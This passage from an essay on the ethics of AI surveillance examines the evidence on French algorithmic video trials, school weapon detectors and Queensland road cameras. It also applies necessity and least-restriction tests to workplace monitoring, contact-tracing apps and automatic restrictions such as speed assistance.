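The software failed almost completely on some types of event. According to the Comité d'évaluation, it mistook car headlights, illuminated signs and fountains at sunrise for fires, and in Cannes it mistook a pavement for a person who had fallen. Only Cannes tested the detection of guns. At the festival, the software flagged people who stretched out an arm or scratched their nose, and it missed some of the guns that police officers wore close to the body. By the Christmas market it could recognise soldiers' rifles, but it still confused weapons with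 pushchairs and bag straps. The software also sometimes classified people sitting still, particularly homeless people, as abandoned objects. This error is worse than the others because it directs security staff towards people who have done nothing wrong and have nowhere else to go.

The lack of data is a more serious problem than the poor results. To find out what the software missed, somebody has to watch the same footage and compare what they see with the alerts. The committee asked for this several times, and also asked for staff to stage events, such as leaving a bag on a platform. Only some operators checked, and only occasionally. The Paris police kept no statistics during the Olympics, saying that officers were not yet used to the software. SNCF compared its incident log with the alerts and found no missed events of the types its cameras had been set to detect. However, when a crowd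 built up at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July, none of the cameras set to measure density had a view of it.

Threshold settings made the software's performance harder to judge. RATP set the threshold for crowd movements so high that the software raised no alerts of this type during the Olympics. This avoided false alarms but gave no evidence of whether the software would detect a stampede. The improvement in Cannes is also ambiguous, because a higher threshold reduces both false and true alarms.

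Very few alerts led anyone to intervene. The Paris police attributed one intervention to the software and SNCF attributed seven, nearly all for people in forbidden zones. RATP reported a few. In Cannes, officers checked one suspected weapon and found a blunt sword won at the funfair. The committee called the operational value "limited but real" (*limité mais réel*) and noted that the Games were an unusual setting in which to assess it because so many police were present. One camera covered a side entrance that officers were already guarding. The software was more useful at Vaires-sur-Marne, where it covered a large uninhabited island with no permanent patrols.

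Dumont and de La Gontrie concluded that the results were too limited and patchy to justify either keeping the system or dropping it. They recommended a longer experiment with better evaluation and noted that all four organisations wanted to continue. Their conclusion is reasonable for the system as a whole, but the results for each type of detection support firmer conclusions. Detecting people in forbidden zones seems worth more study, particularly where there are few staff. The trial gave enough evidence to drop the products tested for detecting fires and falls, and Wintics itself acknowledges that its fall detection had limits that were known when the state bought it.

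France's national human rights commission, the CNCDH, had already criticised the state for multiplying cameras without solid evidence that they work. Its June 2024 opinion on surveillance in public space also warned that people who feel watched may hold back from exercising their freedoms. If ordinary cameras have not been shown to reduce violence, the case for software that helps operators use them is weaker. The evaluation cannot be used to rebut this objection, because it measured alerts and interventions and had no comparison from which to estimate how much harm was prevented.

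### The Nice ruling and the RIPOST law

The legal basis for the experiment expired on 31 March 2025. According to the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025), Parliament had tried to extend it through a transport security bill, but the Constitutional Council struck out the extension in April because it was not even indirectly linked to the original bill. A later law for the 2030 Winter Games revived the experiment until 2027.

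These dates matter because French authorities may not simply add algorithms to their existing street cameras. The city of Nice wanted software to spot vehicles parked illegally outside schools during opening hours and alert the municipal police. The data protection authority, CNIL, advised that the law did not allow this, and Nice challenged the opinion in court. In *Municipality of Nice* (30 January 2026), the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, sided with CNIL. The internal security code allows cameras on public roads, but the court held that this permission does not extend to systematic, automated analysis of their images unless the law expressly says so. Nice also argued that its software was not "high-risk" under the European Union's AI Act, but the court said this made no difference.

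Nice lost solely because it lacked legal authority to use the software. The judges did not consider whether the software protected children, and even excellent evidence that it did would not have changed the ruling. Parliament can provide the legal authority by passing a law, but that would not make the software effective.

It did so in July 2026 with the RIPOST law, a long statute on everyday crime and public order. The text that the Sénat published on final adoption made three main changes to the experiment:

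- **End date.** It now runs until 31 December 2030.
- **Places.** Besides events and the transport that serves them, the software may now monitor buildings and places open to the public that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence, either permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. The interior minister decides which places are on the list.
- **Duration.** Authorisations for events still last one month and are renewable. For exceptional circumstances the limit is three months, also renewable. For permanently exposed places, the authorisation lasts as long as that of the cameras themselves, which is five years and renewable.

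The prefect must suspend an authorisation once the conditions for it are no longer met, a duty the Constitutional Council had already read into the 2023 law. The ban on facial recognition remains.

The Council upheld most of the new law on 14 August but struck down several provisions, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). The extension of algorithmic surveillance remains in the law as article 50. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), which opposes the law, confirms the 2030 date and the new category of places, but mentions only the three-month term. If the final law also keeps the longer term for permanently exposed places, a prefect could approve one of these "experimental" systems for longer than the experiment has left to run. Even without the longer term, renewals could keep a system in place for years.

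During the debates, the government told the Assemblée nationale that its amendment to restore the extension strictly maintained the purposes of the experiment. The dangers are still terrorism and serious harm to people. But in 2023 the purpose was to protect events, which are temporary. At a railway station that the minister considers permanently exposed, the reason for monitoring does not end as it does when an event is over.

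The argument for a longer trial is fairly good. During the debate on the 2030 Games, the parliamentary rapporteur told an Assemblée nationale committee that the first trial had been too short, but that an experiment should not go on forever. A longer trial away from the Games could measure what the first one couldn't. But adding more places and years will not produce that knowledge unless someone looks for missed events. In September, La Quadrature du Net could not say whether the evaluation committee would be reappointed.

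### Phones and seat belts in Queensland

Roadside cameras in the Australian state of Queensland photograph the inside of passing vehicles, and AI flags drivers who seem to be holding a phone or not wearing a seat belt. In a 2025 report on the ethical risks of AI, the Queensland Audit Office counted more than 200 million vehicle assessments in 2024 and about 114,000 fines, or roughly one fine for every 1,800 assessments. The software discards nearly all the images. A contractor's staff review the ones it flags, and state officials then examine the likely offences and decide whether to issue a fine.

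The base rate is therefore much less of a problem here than in a stadium. Nobody has to act on the picture within seconds, so reviewers can discard a doubtful one, and the driver never hears about it. Reviewers still make errors, and the auditors wanted the transport department to assess the system's ethical risks more fully, but a false alarm normally takes only a few seconds of a reviewer's time.

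Fines show that the cameras detect offences, but the audit dealt with governance and did not assess whether they prevent deaths. The indirect case that they do is strong, because seat belts roughly halve the risk of death for people in the front seats and holding a phone clearly makes driving more dangerous. If the cameras lead many more people to buckle up, they probably save lives.

There is much less direct evidence from crashes. More than 300 people died on Queensland's roads in 2024, the third full year of fines. That was more than in 2021, but without a control group, the increase doesn't show that the cameras failed. In New South Wales, which introduced phone cameras earlier, the government relied on modelling that predicted about 100 fewer fatal and serious-injury crashes over five years. The US government also forecast fewer crashes from requiring electronic logging devices, but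 crashes among small trucking firms did not fall. Drivers could also respond to phone cameras in unhelpful ways, such as holding the phone lower, out of the camera's view, and so looking further from the road.

Queensland is in a good position to test whether its cameras reduce crashes. Some of the cameras are mobile, so officials could randomly choose which roads get them first, as a haulage firm could with its depots. Crashes, unlike terrorist attacks, are common enough for such a trial to work across a whole state.

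### Weapons in schools

Schools in the United States have bought two main kinds of AI weapon detection. One analyses footage from ordinary security cameras for visible guns, and the other scans people as they walk through an entrance.

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed a 16-year-old girl in the cafeteria, wounded another student and then killed himself. The school's cameras used gun detection software from Omnilert, but it did not flag his gun. According to the school district, the cameras could not get a clear view of the weapon from where the gunman was. The software later flagged the guns of the police officers who responded.

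This failure reflects the limits of the method more than the quality of the image recognition. A camera can detect a gun only when the gun is visible, and a student who plans a shooting will usually keep it hidden until moments before firing. Even a perfect detector would often give only a few seconds' warning. That might be enough to lock some doors or bring an ambulance sooner, but this benefit is much smaller than "preventing school shootings" suggests.

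In October 2025, Omnilert's software flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, who was sitting outside after football practice with an empty crisp packet. The district's security staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it, but the principal did not realise this and contacted the school's police officer, who called for support. Officers arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed the boy before they found the packet. Omnilert said its process had worked as intended, since it had passed a possible threat to people for checking.

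That defence is correct about the software and inadequate for the system as a whole. Human review is supposed to make a high rate of false alarms tolerable, and here the reviewers got the answer right, but the result did not reach the person who was about to act on the alert. In a school of 1,000 pupils, a false alarm rate of only 1 in 1,000 per pupil per day would mean about one false alarm every school day. With that many chances, even a rare breakdown in communication will eventually put an innocent child in front of armed police. (What the school and the company owe a child in that position is a matter of reciprocity.)

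Evolv advertised its walk-through scanners as better than metal detectors at telling weapons from harmless objects. In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the company of making false claims about this ability. According to the FTC's complaint, the scanners missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used to stab another student in October 2022. School officials then made the scanners more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to about 50%. A school that adjusts its scanners to miss fewer knives has to search more pencil cases and laptops.

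Evolv settled without admitting the allegations. The settlement bars it from making unsupported claims about what its scanners detect and lets some schools cancel their contracts. Evolv stressed that the case concerned its past marketing, not the scanners' ability to protect people. This is true in a narrow sense, because the FTC did not have to prove that the scanners fail to make schools safer. But a school that bought the scanners because of the advertised detection rate can no longer rely on that rate as evidence, and needs another reason to believe that they probably reduce harm.

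The two incidents in Antioch and Baltimore County are not enough to work out an error rate. A district would need to know how many guns its cameras missed and how many alerts its staff dismissed each month.

### Deploying an unproven system as a trial

Childress and colleagues require that a measure be likely to protect people, and an unproven system can't meet that standard. But if the standard ruled out every trial, nobody could collect the evidence needed to meet it. Upshur's exception for new epidemics doesn't apply here, since neither weapons in schools nor crowds at stations are new.

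A better justification for a trial is that it produces knowledge, in which the people under the cameras also have an interest. This justifies a trial only while it is likely to produce that knowledge, and only at the scale needed to answer the question. If Parliament could have predicted in 2023 that the Olympic experiment would leave it unable to decide, the experiment was hard to justify on this ground. It might still have been justified as security for the Games, but it would then have had to meet the ordinary standard of effectiveness.

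Evaluators should first measure the detection rate, and staging events is a cheap way to do it. If staff leave 100 bags in stations and the software catches 90, the true rate for similar bags is probably between about 83% and 94%. Even a perfect score on a small test leaves doubt, because software that catches all of 30 staged bags could still be missing up to about one in ten. Staff should choose the times and places at random, since a bag in an empty corridor is much easier to detect than one in a crowd. Evaluators should also watch a random sample of the footage that raised no alert, because staged events cover only the dangers that somebody thought of.

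Evaluators should also count false alarms by their consequences. The French distinction between technically wrong and operationally useless alerts is a good start. A trial should then record how many alerts operators dismissed, how many led staff to approach someone, and how many of those people had done nothing wrong. Separate counts for groups such as homeless people would show whether the mistakes affect them more often.

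The hardest thing to establish is what would have happened without the alerts. Operators could run the software every day but hide its alerts on randomly chosen days. If staff reach people on the tracks two minutes sooner on days with alerts, the software is useful. If they arrive at the same time, they would have noticed anyway. This design also deals with the problem of the Games, since the number of police would be about the same on both kinds of day. For a gun or a fire, hiding a live alert would be indefensible, so evaluators would have to rely on drills.

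Terrorist attacks are too rare for any trial to measure a system's effect by counting them. The best available evidence would come from testing separately whether the software detects the event, whether the operator believes the alert, and whether someone arrives in time to do something useful. Each step needs its own test because the system has no benefit if any one of them fails. If the software detects 80% of events, operators act correctly on 70% of those alerts, and help arrives in time in half of those cases, the system makes a difference in 28% of events.

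Before switching over the first camera, the organisers should also write down which results would end the trial. For example, they might require the software to catch at least 80% of staged abandoned bags, with no more than five useless alerts for each relevant one. Reasonable people will disagree about the exact numbers, but they can argue about them before anyone has a contract to protect. Someone other than the users and the vendor should count the detections and alerts, and the authorisation should lapse if the results are not published.

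## Necessity and least restriction: comparing monitoring with its alternatives

Good evidence that a camera reduces harm does not justify using it if a less restrictive measure would work as well. This necessity test can be hard to apply because people can disagree about which measures count as alternatives, and even more about what the measures are supposed to achieve.

### What "necessary" means

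The bioethicists Timothy Allen and Michael Selgelid examined this criterion in *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics* (2017). They note that in ordinary speech, a step is necessary if there is no other way to reach the goal. Childress and colleagues cannot mean this, because in their tuberculosis example both rewards and detention would get patients to finish their treatment, so neither would be necessary and health officers could use neither. A haulage firm can likewise always prevent fatigue crashes some other way, such as by leaving its lorries parked, so no camera would ever pass the test. Allen and Selgelid conclude that the moral costs of a measure must be necessary, meaning that nobody could reach the same goal at a lower moral cost.

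They next claim that necessity and least infringement, which Childress and colleagues list as two of five separate conditions, are logically equivalent. If a measure passes necessity, no equally effective alternative infringes less, which is what least infringement requires. By the same reasoning, any measure that meets least infringement also passes necessity.

Childress and colleagues do hint at a way to keep them apart when they write that coercion must be necessary "in degree as well as kind". Officials would first choose the mildest kind of measure, such as a tax instead of a ban, and then the mildest version of it. Allen and Selgelid object that there is no sharp line between differences of kind and differences of degree, since a tax of 1,000,000%, which would raise the price of a soft drink to about $30,000, is in effect a ban. They also object that a mild kind of measure can include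 some harsh examples. Suppose a 20% tax on large sugary drinks, charged only in the poorest areas, prevented as much obesity as a nationwide ban. Taxes usually infringe less than bans, but this one puts the whole burden on the people who are worst off, so the ban may well be less objectionable.

An employer has to compare particular systems rather than rank types of technology, because how intrusive a system is depends on its settings, what it stores and who can look at the data. A cab camera that sounds an alarm and stores nothing probably intrudes less than a wristband that sends a driver's heart rate to the employer day and night, even though a camera seems more intrusive than a wristband.

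Allen and Selgelid add that Childress and colleagues count every kind of moral drawback, while a "least restrictive" rule like Upshur's counts only loss of liberty. A firm that can afford cameras for half of its lorries could draw lots or put all the cameras in the cabs of agency drivers. The same number of people lose the same amount of privacy either way, but singling out the agency drivers is less fair. If the two plans prevented equally many crashes, both could pass a test of least restriction, but the plan that singles out agency drivers could still fail necessity.

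### The dispute over trans fats

Necessity ranks only measures that are equally effective. A dispute about trans fat bans, which parts of the United States had adopted to improve public health, illustrates this limit. David Resnik argued in 2010 that such bans might fail both necessity and least infringement, because education and food labels together might work as well and would leave people free to choose what they ate. He acknowledged that whether they would work as well was an open empirical question.

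James Wilson and Angus Dawson replied that Resnik had counted only the loss of liberty. They argued that people would very probably die while officials waited to see whether labels worked, and that the comparison should include those deaths. In their view, testing for necessity means asking whether another policy has a better balance of moral benefits and drawbacks.

Allen and Selgelid agree that Resnik looked too narrowly at liberty, but they think Wilson and Dawson misread the necessity condition. They imagine an education campaign that produces 10 units of benefit for 1 unit of cost, and a quarantine that produces 20 for 10. Education has by far the better ratio, but quarantine does twice as much good, so the two are not equally effective and the necessity condition does not favour either. The net benefit is 9 for education and 10 for quarantine. Someone who compares ratios would therefore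 choose education, while someone who compares net benefits would choose quarantine, and only balancing can settle that disagreement.

The deaths that worried Wilson and Dawson are what Allen and Selgelid call forgone benefits, meaning harm that continues because officials chose a weaker measure or waited. The necessity condition compares only the burdens that measures themselves cause, because choosing the gentler of two equally effective measures forgoes no benefit. Only someone who already knows how well the alternatives work can therefore apply the condition.

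Wilson and Dawson also complained that officials count liberty twice, once when they weigh benefits against burdens and again when they look for alternatives. Allen and Selgelid reply that a houseplant needs enough water but not so much that it drowns, and nobody thinks that stating both conditions gives water too much importance. Their reply seems right, because whether a loss of liberty is worth it and whether some of it was avoidable are separate questions.

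Allen and Selgelid are less convincing on the burden of proof. Childress and colleagues place it on whoever prefers the more coercive policy. Allen and Selgelid call this dubious because delay also leads to deaths, and because a person who says that labels work as well as a ban should have some evidence. They would keep the framework neutral. That is reasonable for a health ministry facing a new policy question, but in a haulage firm the employer chooses the system, holds the crash records and decides whether to try anything else, and drivers who suggest shorter shifts have no way to test them. European and British data protection law puts the burden on the organisation that collects the data, which mattered in both the Serco and Amazon cases.

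### When the more intrusive option works better

Often the more intrusive option is also somewhat more effective. At the Australian freight company, Guardian's alarms alone reduced fatigue events by 66%, while alarms combined with calls reduced them by about 95%. But the employer learns about each event through the calls. The necessity test cannot rule out the calls, because the alarms alone prevent fewer events.

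Read strictly, the criterion would let a vendor avoid it by showing that an intrusive product worked 1% better than a gentle one. Nancy Kass's 2001 framework, which Allen and Selgelid quote, prevents this by requiring officials to choose the less burdensome option as long as "benefits are not significantly reduced". A 1% difference would not be enough to justify choosing the intrusive product, but the difference between 66% and 95% might be. Kass does not say how large a reduction is significant, but her version suits real evidence better because trials can almost never show that two measures are exactly equal. It also does not require officials to choose a gentle measure that barely works, such as the warning lights that had no clear effect without coaching.

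Where the difference is significant, the extra benefit has to justify the extra burden. Otherwise, a company could claim that the full 95% reduction outweighs the drivers' loss of privacy, without mentioning that most of the reduction came from a buzzer. The company has to justify telling managers about each event in order to avoid 29 more. There may also be an intermediate option, in which an outside analyst phones the driver and insists on a break without giving the employer a name. If that worked nearly as well, the employer would have no good reason to demand names.

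Allen and Selgelid would go further and replace pass-or-fail conditions with scales, so that a measure is more acceptable the more effective, necessary and so on it is. Strong performance on one scale could then make up for weak performance on another. This handles uncertainty well, since employers are rarely sure that a system is the least intrusive one that would work. But a large safety benefit could also excuse a pointless intrusion. Suppose a fatigue camera has a microphone that contributes nothing to safety. Under pass-or-fail conditions, the employer must remove the microphone, however many crashes the camera prevents. On a scale, the system would score higher without the microphone, but it might still score well enough with it for the employer to keep the microphone.

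### How the choice of goal decides the answer

An employer who wants to prevent fatigue crashes has many alternatives to a camera, including shorter shifts, fewer night runs and paid rest stops. If the employer instead defines the goal as detecting drowsy drivers, these measures drop out of the comparison because they don't detect drowsiness. The camera then passes the necessity test because the goal describes what the camera does, which leaves almost no alternatives.

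Allen and Selgelid have a related worry, that the least infringement condition could wrongly exclude combinations of measures. If officials could use only the least infringing way to protect the public from an epidemic, they would have to choose between quarantine and extra medicine, even though using both would save more people. To avoid this, Allen and Selgelid distinguish an overarching goal from its subgoals and argue that the condition should apply only among measures that share a subgoal. Quarantine slows the spread of the disease and medicine reduces the harm to people who already have it, so officials would not have to choose between them.

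This solves the problem for epidemics but gives employers a loophole. Detecting drowsy drivers is a valid subgoal of preventing crashes, but if an employer has to compare cameras only with other ways of detecting drowsiness, it never has to consider changing the drivers' shifts.

A safer approach is to define the goal as preventing injuries and then compare whole packages of measures. Suppose a group of fleets has 100 fatigue crashes a year. Better schedules alone would prevent 40 of them, and alarms alone would prevent 50. If the alarms work equally well under either schedule, adding them to better schedules would halve the remaining 60 crashes, so the two measures together would prevent 70. The fleets may use both, but they have to justify watching the drivers by the 30 additional crashes that the alarms would prevent, not by 50. If better schedules could prevent 95 crashes, the alarms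 would prevent only two or three more.

The criterion concerns moral harms, and the expense of shorter shifts, which employers will object to, is not automatically one of them. If expense alone could eliminate an alternative, monitoring would nearly always pass, because a camera costs much less than a driver's time. But drivers paid by the mile would lose income with shorter shifts, and some of them might prefer the camera. The firm would also need more drivers to move the same freight, and the new drivers might crash more often. The firm should count these harms against shorter shifts.

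A goal can also be too broad. If the aim is to "prevent road deaths", moving freight by rail becomes an alternative, and a haulier can't choose that. It seems fair to judge each organisation only against the alternatives within its power. A haulier controls its schedules and pay scheme, while a government that requires monitoring could also change the rules on hours and pay for every firm.

### The EU's rule on emotion recognition

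The European Union has done much of the comparison in advance for one kind of monitoring, emotion recognition. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as faces and voices, in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. In the Act's explanatory recitals, legislators expressed concern mainly that the science is weak, because people express the same emotion differently across cultures and situations, and that workers and pupils have little power to refuse.

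Drowsiness cameras mostly fall outside the ban. The recitals treat pain and fatigue as physical states, not emotions, and mention systems that detect tired pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. A haulier therefore does not need the safety exception to detect closed eyes, but would need it if the software also classified drivers as angry or anxious, which the same camera might be able to do after an update.

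The European Commission interpreted the exception narrowly in its February 2025 guidelines. Safety reasons mean the protection of life and health, so an employer cannot use the exception to catch thieves or prevent fraud. General monitoring of stress at work does not qualify, nor does detecting burnout or depression. Where the exception might apply, the employer must show an explicit need, limit the use in time and scale, and consider whether less intrusive means would achieve the same purpose. The guidelines do not bind courts, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what the ban means.

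The Commission has in effect put a necessity test inside the safety exception. It excludes burnout, even though burnout and depression damage health and the exception exists to protect health. The exclusion is easier to defend because an employer can run an anonymous survey, reduce workloads or pay for confidential counselling, none of which gives managers a record of anyone's moods. Substitutes are harder to think of when the danger is immediate, as when a crane operator panics while moving a load over other workers. A system meant to detect that panic would have a better claim to the exception, provided it worked.

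### Serco Leisure and the problem of cheating

The Serco Leisure case was about pay, not safety, but it shows how a regulator reasons about alternatives. The UK's data protection regulator ordered the company and its partner trusts to stop using facial recognition and fingerprint scans to record when more than 2,000 staff at 38 leisure centres arrived and left (ICO, 2024). It found that the company had not shown why it needed the scans when ID cards or fobs were available. Biometric data is also harder to replace than a lost card because, as the commissioner John Edwards pointed out, people cannot reset their faces.

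According to the law firm DLA Piper, Serco said that staff made mistakes on manual sign-in sheets, that a minority abused them, and that employees also misused ID cards. If so, these alternatives were less effective than facial recognition, because it is much easier to clock in with an absent colleague's card than with that colleague's face. The necessity criterion, read strictly, would then not rule out facial recognition.

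The regulator rejected the argument anyway. Serco had not shown that eliminating abuse was necessary rather than just a further benefit to the company, and there was little sign that it had considered other remedies, such as disciplining the people who cheated. In effect, the regulator did not let Serco change the goal from recording attendance to recording it with no cheating at all. It also compared the scans with cards and discipline used together, which Serco had apparently not tried. DLA Piper thinks an employer could still win such a case with evidence that abuse was widespread and less intrusive methods had failed. Allowing such evidence seems right, since refusing to consider it would mean banning the technology outright.

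### Amazon's scanners in France

Two French authorities reached opposite conclusions about the same equipment in Amazon's warehouses. Workers carry handheld scanners that record each item they store, pick or pack. Software compares the times of the scans with fixed limits, which takes little or no AI, and produces indicators for supervisors. In December 2023, the data protection authority, CNIL, fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) gives the reasons. Amazon appealed to the Conseil d'État, which ruled on 23 December 2025. The trade news site PPC Land quotes the ruling at length.

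| Indicator | Trigger | CNIL | Conseil d'État |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stow Machine Gun" | Worker scans an item for storage less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one | Unlawful: monitors storage work to the nearest second | Lawful: flags possible errors and does not make anyone work faster |
| "Idle time" | Scanner is inactive for more than ten minutes | Unlawful: workers may have to justify any interruption | Lawful: ignores shorter pauses and does not govern legal breaks |
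| "Latency" | Scanner is inactive for one to ten minutes, around breaks and at the start or end of a shift | Unlawful: workers may have to justify even very short pauses | Lawful: covers only limited periods |

Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, a commentary on the original fine, explains why Amazon wanted the indicators. A worker who stores an item in under 1.25 seconds has probably skipped a step, which can put stock in the wrong place or create a safety risk. A long pause may mean that the equipment has failed, or that the worker needs help or is taking an unauthorised break. Amazon argued that supervisors could not personally check whether thousands of people were at their stations.

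CNIL accepted that quality and safety in the warehouses were legitimate aims, but argued largely that Amazon had alternatives. Amazon already had many other real-time indicators, and weekly totals would show which workers needed training. This is a strong argument for training, since a worker who keeps making the same mistake will stand out by the end of the week. It is weaker for finding an item that someone has just put on the wrong shelf, because a weekly total comes too late. CNIL answered that supervisors could rely on the other real-time data, but did not explain in its summary which of those data would reveal the misplaced item.

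The Conseil d'État looked mainly at when each indicator is triggered. It found the idle-time indicator proportionate because it is triggered only after a scanner has been inactive for more than ten minutes. ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026*, a digest of rulings for Europe's administrative courts, reports that the court concluded the indicators did not exceed what Amazon's legitimate interests required and did not excessively infringe workers' rights to privacy or to healthy and safe working conditions.

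To report one long pause, the system must track the scanner all day. CNIL counted that constant tracking as the intrusion, while the court counted the occasions on which it produced a report. Workers can feel both, and someone who knows that a clock is running may hurry even if it never reaches ten minutes. However, Amazon needs most of the scans anyway to know where its stock is, and CNIL did not object to the scanners themselves. Because the indicators reuse those records to time the worker, the court's position is easier to defend than it would be for a camera that a firm installed only to watch people.

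The changes Amazon offered suggest that its warehouses could run with less intrusive monitoring. According to Wolters Kluwer, the company told CNIL during the proceedings that it would stop using the 1.25-second indicator, raise the idle-time limit to 30 minutes and keep the data for seven days instead of 31. This was not an admission that the stricter monitoring was unnecessary, since a company that faces a large fine may offer changes that hurt its business.

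Both authorities agreed that keeping every indicator for 31 days was unlawful. Amazon used the records for purposes including reassigning and coaching workers, planning shifts and appraising performance. It had to show why each indicator was necessary for the whole period, and the court held that it had not done so. The court cut the fine to €15 million, which also covered breaches Amazon did not contest, such as poor information for temporary workers and weak security for its video surveillance.

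Least restriction is probably easiest to apply to data retention, because a less intrusive option, deleting the data sooner, is always available. For example, once an analyst has dismissed a cab camera clip as a false alarm, it has little further use in protecting the driver, and a company that wants to keep it for a month should be able to say why.

### Contact-tracing apps

Contact-tracing apps for COVID-19 used little or no AI, but they are a useful example because governments could choose between two designs for the same job. Norway launched its first app, Smittestopp, in April 2020. It recorded the phone's location by GPS, detected nearby phones by Bluetooth, and sent both kinds of data to a central store. In June, the Norwegian data protection authority announced that it intended to ban this processing. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health disagreed and warned that the country would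 be less prepared for a new wave of infections, but it halted the app and deleted the data.

The authority considered both effectiveness and necessity. Few people in Norway were catching the virus by then, about 600,000 people were using the app, and the function that warned contacts was still being tested. The institute also had not shown that contact tracing required location data.

Other countries were already building decentralised contact-tracing apps. With these apps, phones that come close to each other exchange random codes by Bluetooth and store them. A user who tests positive can upload the codes that their own phone sent out. Every other phone downloads the list, compares it with the codes it has received, and warns its owner if there is enough of a match. Because the matching happens on each phone, the server holds no record of who met whom or where.

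In the Norwegian case, necessity also depended on how the goal was defined. The institute wanted to use the app to study people's movements and judge whether distancing rules were working. Location data are useful for that, unlike random codes. The intrusive design looked necessary if a single app had to both trace contacts and study movement. But tracing alone did not need GPS, and anonymous counts from mobile phone networks might have been enough to study movement. The authority objected that users could not agree to one purpose without the other. In December 2020, Norway launched a new app with a decentralised design.

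Nobody ran a trial comparing centralised and decentralised contact-tracing apps. England first tested a centralised app, without location tracking, on the Isle of Wight and abandoned it in June 2020, after it recognised only about 4% of nearby iPhones in tests. The decentralised system recognised nearly all of them but was worse at judging distance. These results don't isolate the effect of the more private design, because Apple restricted how apps could use Bluetooth in the background and lifted the restriction only for the decentralised system it had built with Google. Still, a government has to choose among the options that exist, and here the more private one also worked better on many phones.

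The decentralised NHS COVID-19 app launched in England and Wales in September 2020. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) estimated its effect up to the end of 2020. About 16.5 million people, or 28% of the population, used the app regularly, and it sent about 1.7 million warnings. Roughly 6% of the people it warned later tested positive, about the same share as among people contacted by human tracers. A model based on the warnings estimated that the app prevented 284,000 infections, with a plausible range from 108,000 to 450,000. A comparison of neighbouring areas with different shares of app users gave an estimate of 594,000, with a range from 317,000 to 914,000.

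The lower estimate is safer to rely on because people in areas with many users may also have been more careful in other ways, and the researchers could adjust for only some of those differences. A later study by several of the same researchers estimated that the app prevented about a million cases and 9,600 deaths in its first year. Even if the true figures were half as large, the app would easily meet the effectiveness criterion.

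A government that preferred a central store would therefore have to show a significant extra benefit. Possible benefits are that officials could see where outbreaks were growing and check whether people stayed at home after a warning. Officials could not see whom the NHS app had warned, so nobody could enforce its advice, whereas people could be fined for ignoring a human tracer's instruction. The lack of enforcement probably reduced compliance, though it may also have persuaded more people to install the app. A further drawback of a central store is that other agencies may want its data, as later happened when police used contact-tracing data.

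The app affected people's movements as well as their privacy. For each person who tested positive after a warning, about 16 others were warned but did not test positive. Many of them stayed at home for days, and the decentralised design did not prevent this. In August 2021, after record numbers of warnings, the government shortened the period over which the app looked for contacts of people who tested positive without symptoms, from five days to two.

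## Systems that restrict people automatically

The NHS app could only advise people to stay at home. Other systems impose restrictions automatically, by slowing a car, preventing it from starting or closing a station gate to one passenger. An error in one of these systems harms the person much more.

### The intervention ladder

Public health ethics has a well-known tool for comparing measures by how much they interfere with people. The intervention ladder in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public health*, a 2007 report from an independent British advisory body, has eight rungs:

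1. Do nothing, or simply monitor the situation.
2. Provide information, such as a campaign to encourage walking.
3. Enable choice, for example with a programme for people who want to stop smoking.
4. Change the default, so that a restaurant serves a healthy side dish unless the customer asks for chips.
5. Offer incentives, such as tax breaks on bicycles.
6. Impose disincentives, such as taxes on cigarettes.
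7. Restrict choice, for example by removing unhealthy ingredients from food.
8. Eliminate choice, as with the compulsory isolation of infectious patients.

Higher rungs need stronger justification. The Council did not intend the ladder as a formula, and it held that doing nothing also needs a defence, since a government that set no limits on speed or blood alcohol might let people die. In its example of the lower rungs failing, information campaigns did not get most people to wear seat belts, and use became nearly universal only when the law required it.

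Monitoring appears on the bottom rung, but there it means that officials track a situation, for example by counting cases of a disease. A camera that watches one driver's eyelids for a whole shift is quite different. It has no obvious place on the ladder, because the Council ranked policies mainly by how far they limit choice, and the camera by itself takes away privacy, not choice. *Snakes and ladders*, a critique in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, argues that the ladder conflicts with the Council's own values and is likely to lead to poor decisions. This criticism has some merit, because the Council also cares about health inequalities and community, and a measure's rung doesn't indicate how it affects either.

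A ladder is still useful for AI systems if it ranks what happens after an alert.

| Rung | Example | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|
| Private warning | A buzzer in the cab | A moment's distraction |
| Report to a supervisor | A clip in the fleet manager's inbox | An awkward conversation and an entry in a file |
| Penalty | A fine or a cut in pay | Money, and the time it takes to contest it |
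| Temporary block | A lorry that will not start for an hour | A late delivery or a stranded driver |
| Exclusion | A ban from a shop, or from all public transport | Access to work, travel or services until somebody lifts the ban |

The order usually holds, but a large fine can be worse than a ten-minute block. Allen and Selgelid found the same problem with ranking taxes below bans.

The same detector can pass the criteria on one rung and fail on the next. Suppose a fatigue alarm prevents half of the crashes that drowsy drivers would otherwise have, and that this benefit is worth 100 times the nuisance of all its false alarms. The fleet then connects the detector to the ignition, so that each alert stops the lorry for an hour. At best the block prevents all the crashes, which doubles the benefit to 200. But each false alarm now costs a rested driver an hour instead of a second, so the nuisance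 rises from 1 to 3,600. Nothing about the camera or its accuracy has changed. (Treating an hour as exactly 3,600 times as bad as a second is crude, but the gap is so wide that the exact figure hardly matters.)

An engineer can partly compensate by requiring more evidence for a harsher response. The buzzer might sound after 1.5 seconds of closed eyes, and the block might follow only after several such events in ten minutes. That reduces mistaken blocks but lets some drowsy people keep driving.

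### Speed assistance in the European Union

Since 2024, every new car sold in the European Union has had to include intelligent speed assistance, which compares the car's speed with the local limit. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the technical rules. The system works out the limit from a camera, map data or both. The carmaker chooses whether the system warns the driver or controls the speed. A warning can be a flashing light with a short sound, or an accelerator pedal that vibrates or pushes back. Speed control begins to cut engine power within 1.5 seconds of the car exceeding the limit.

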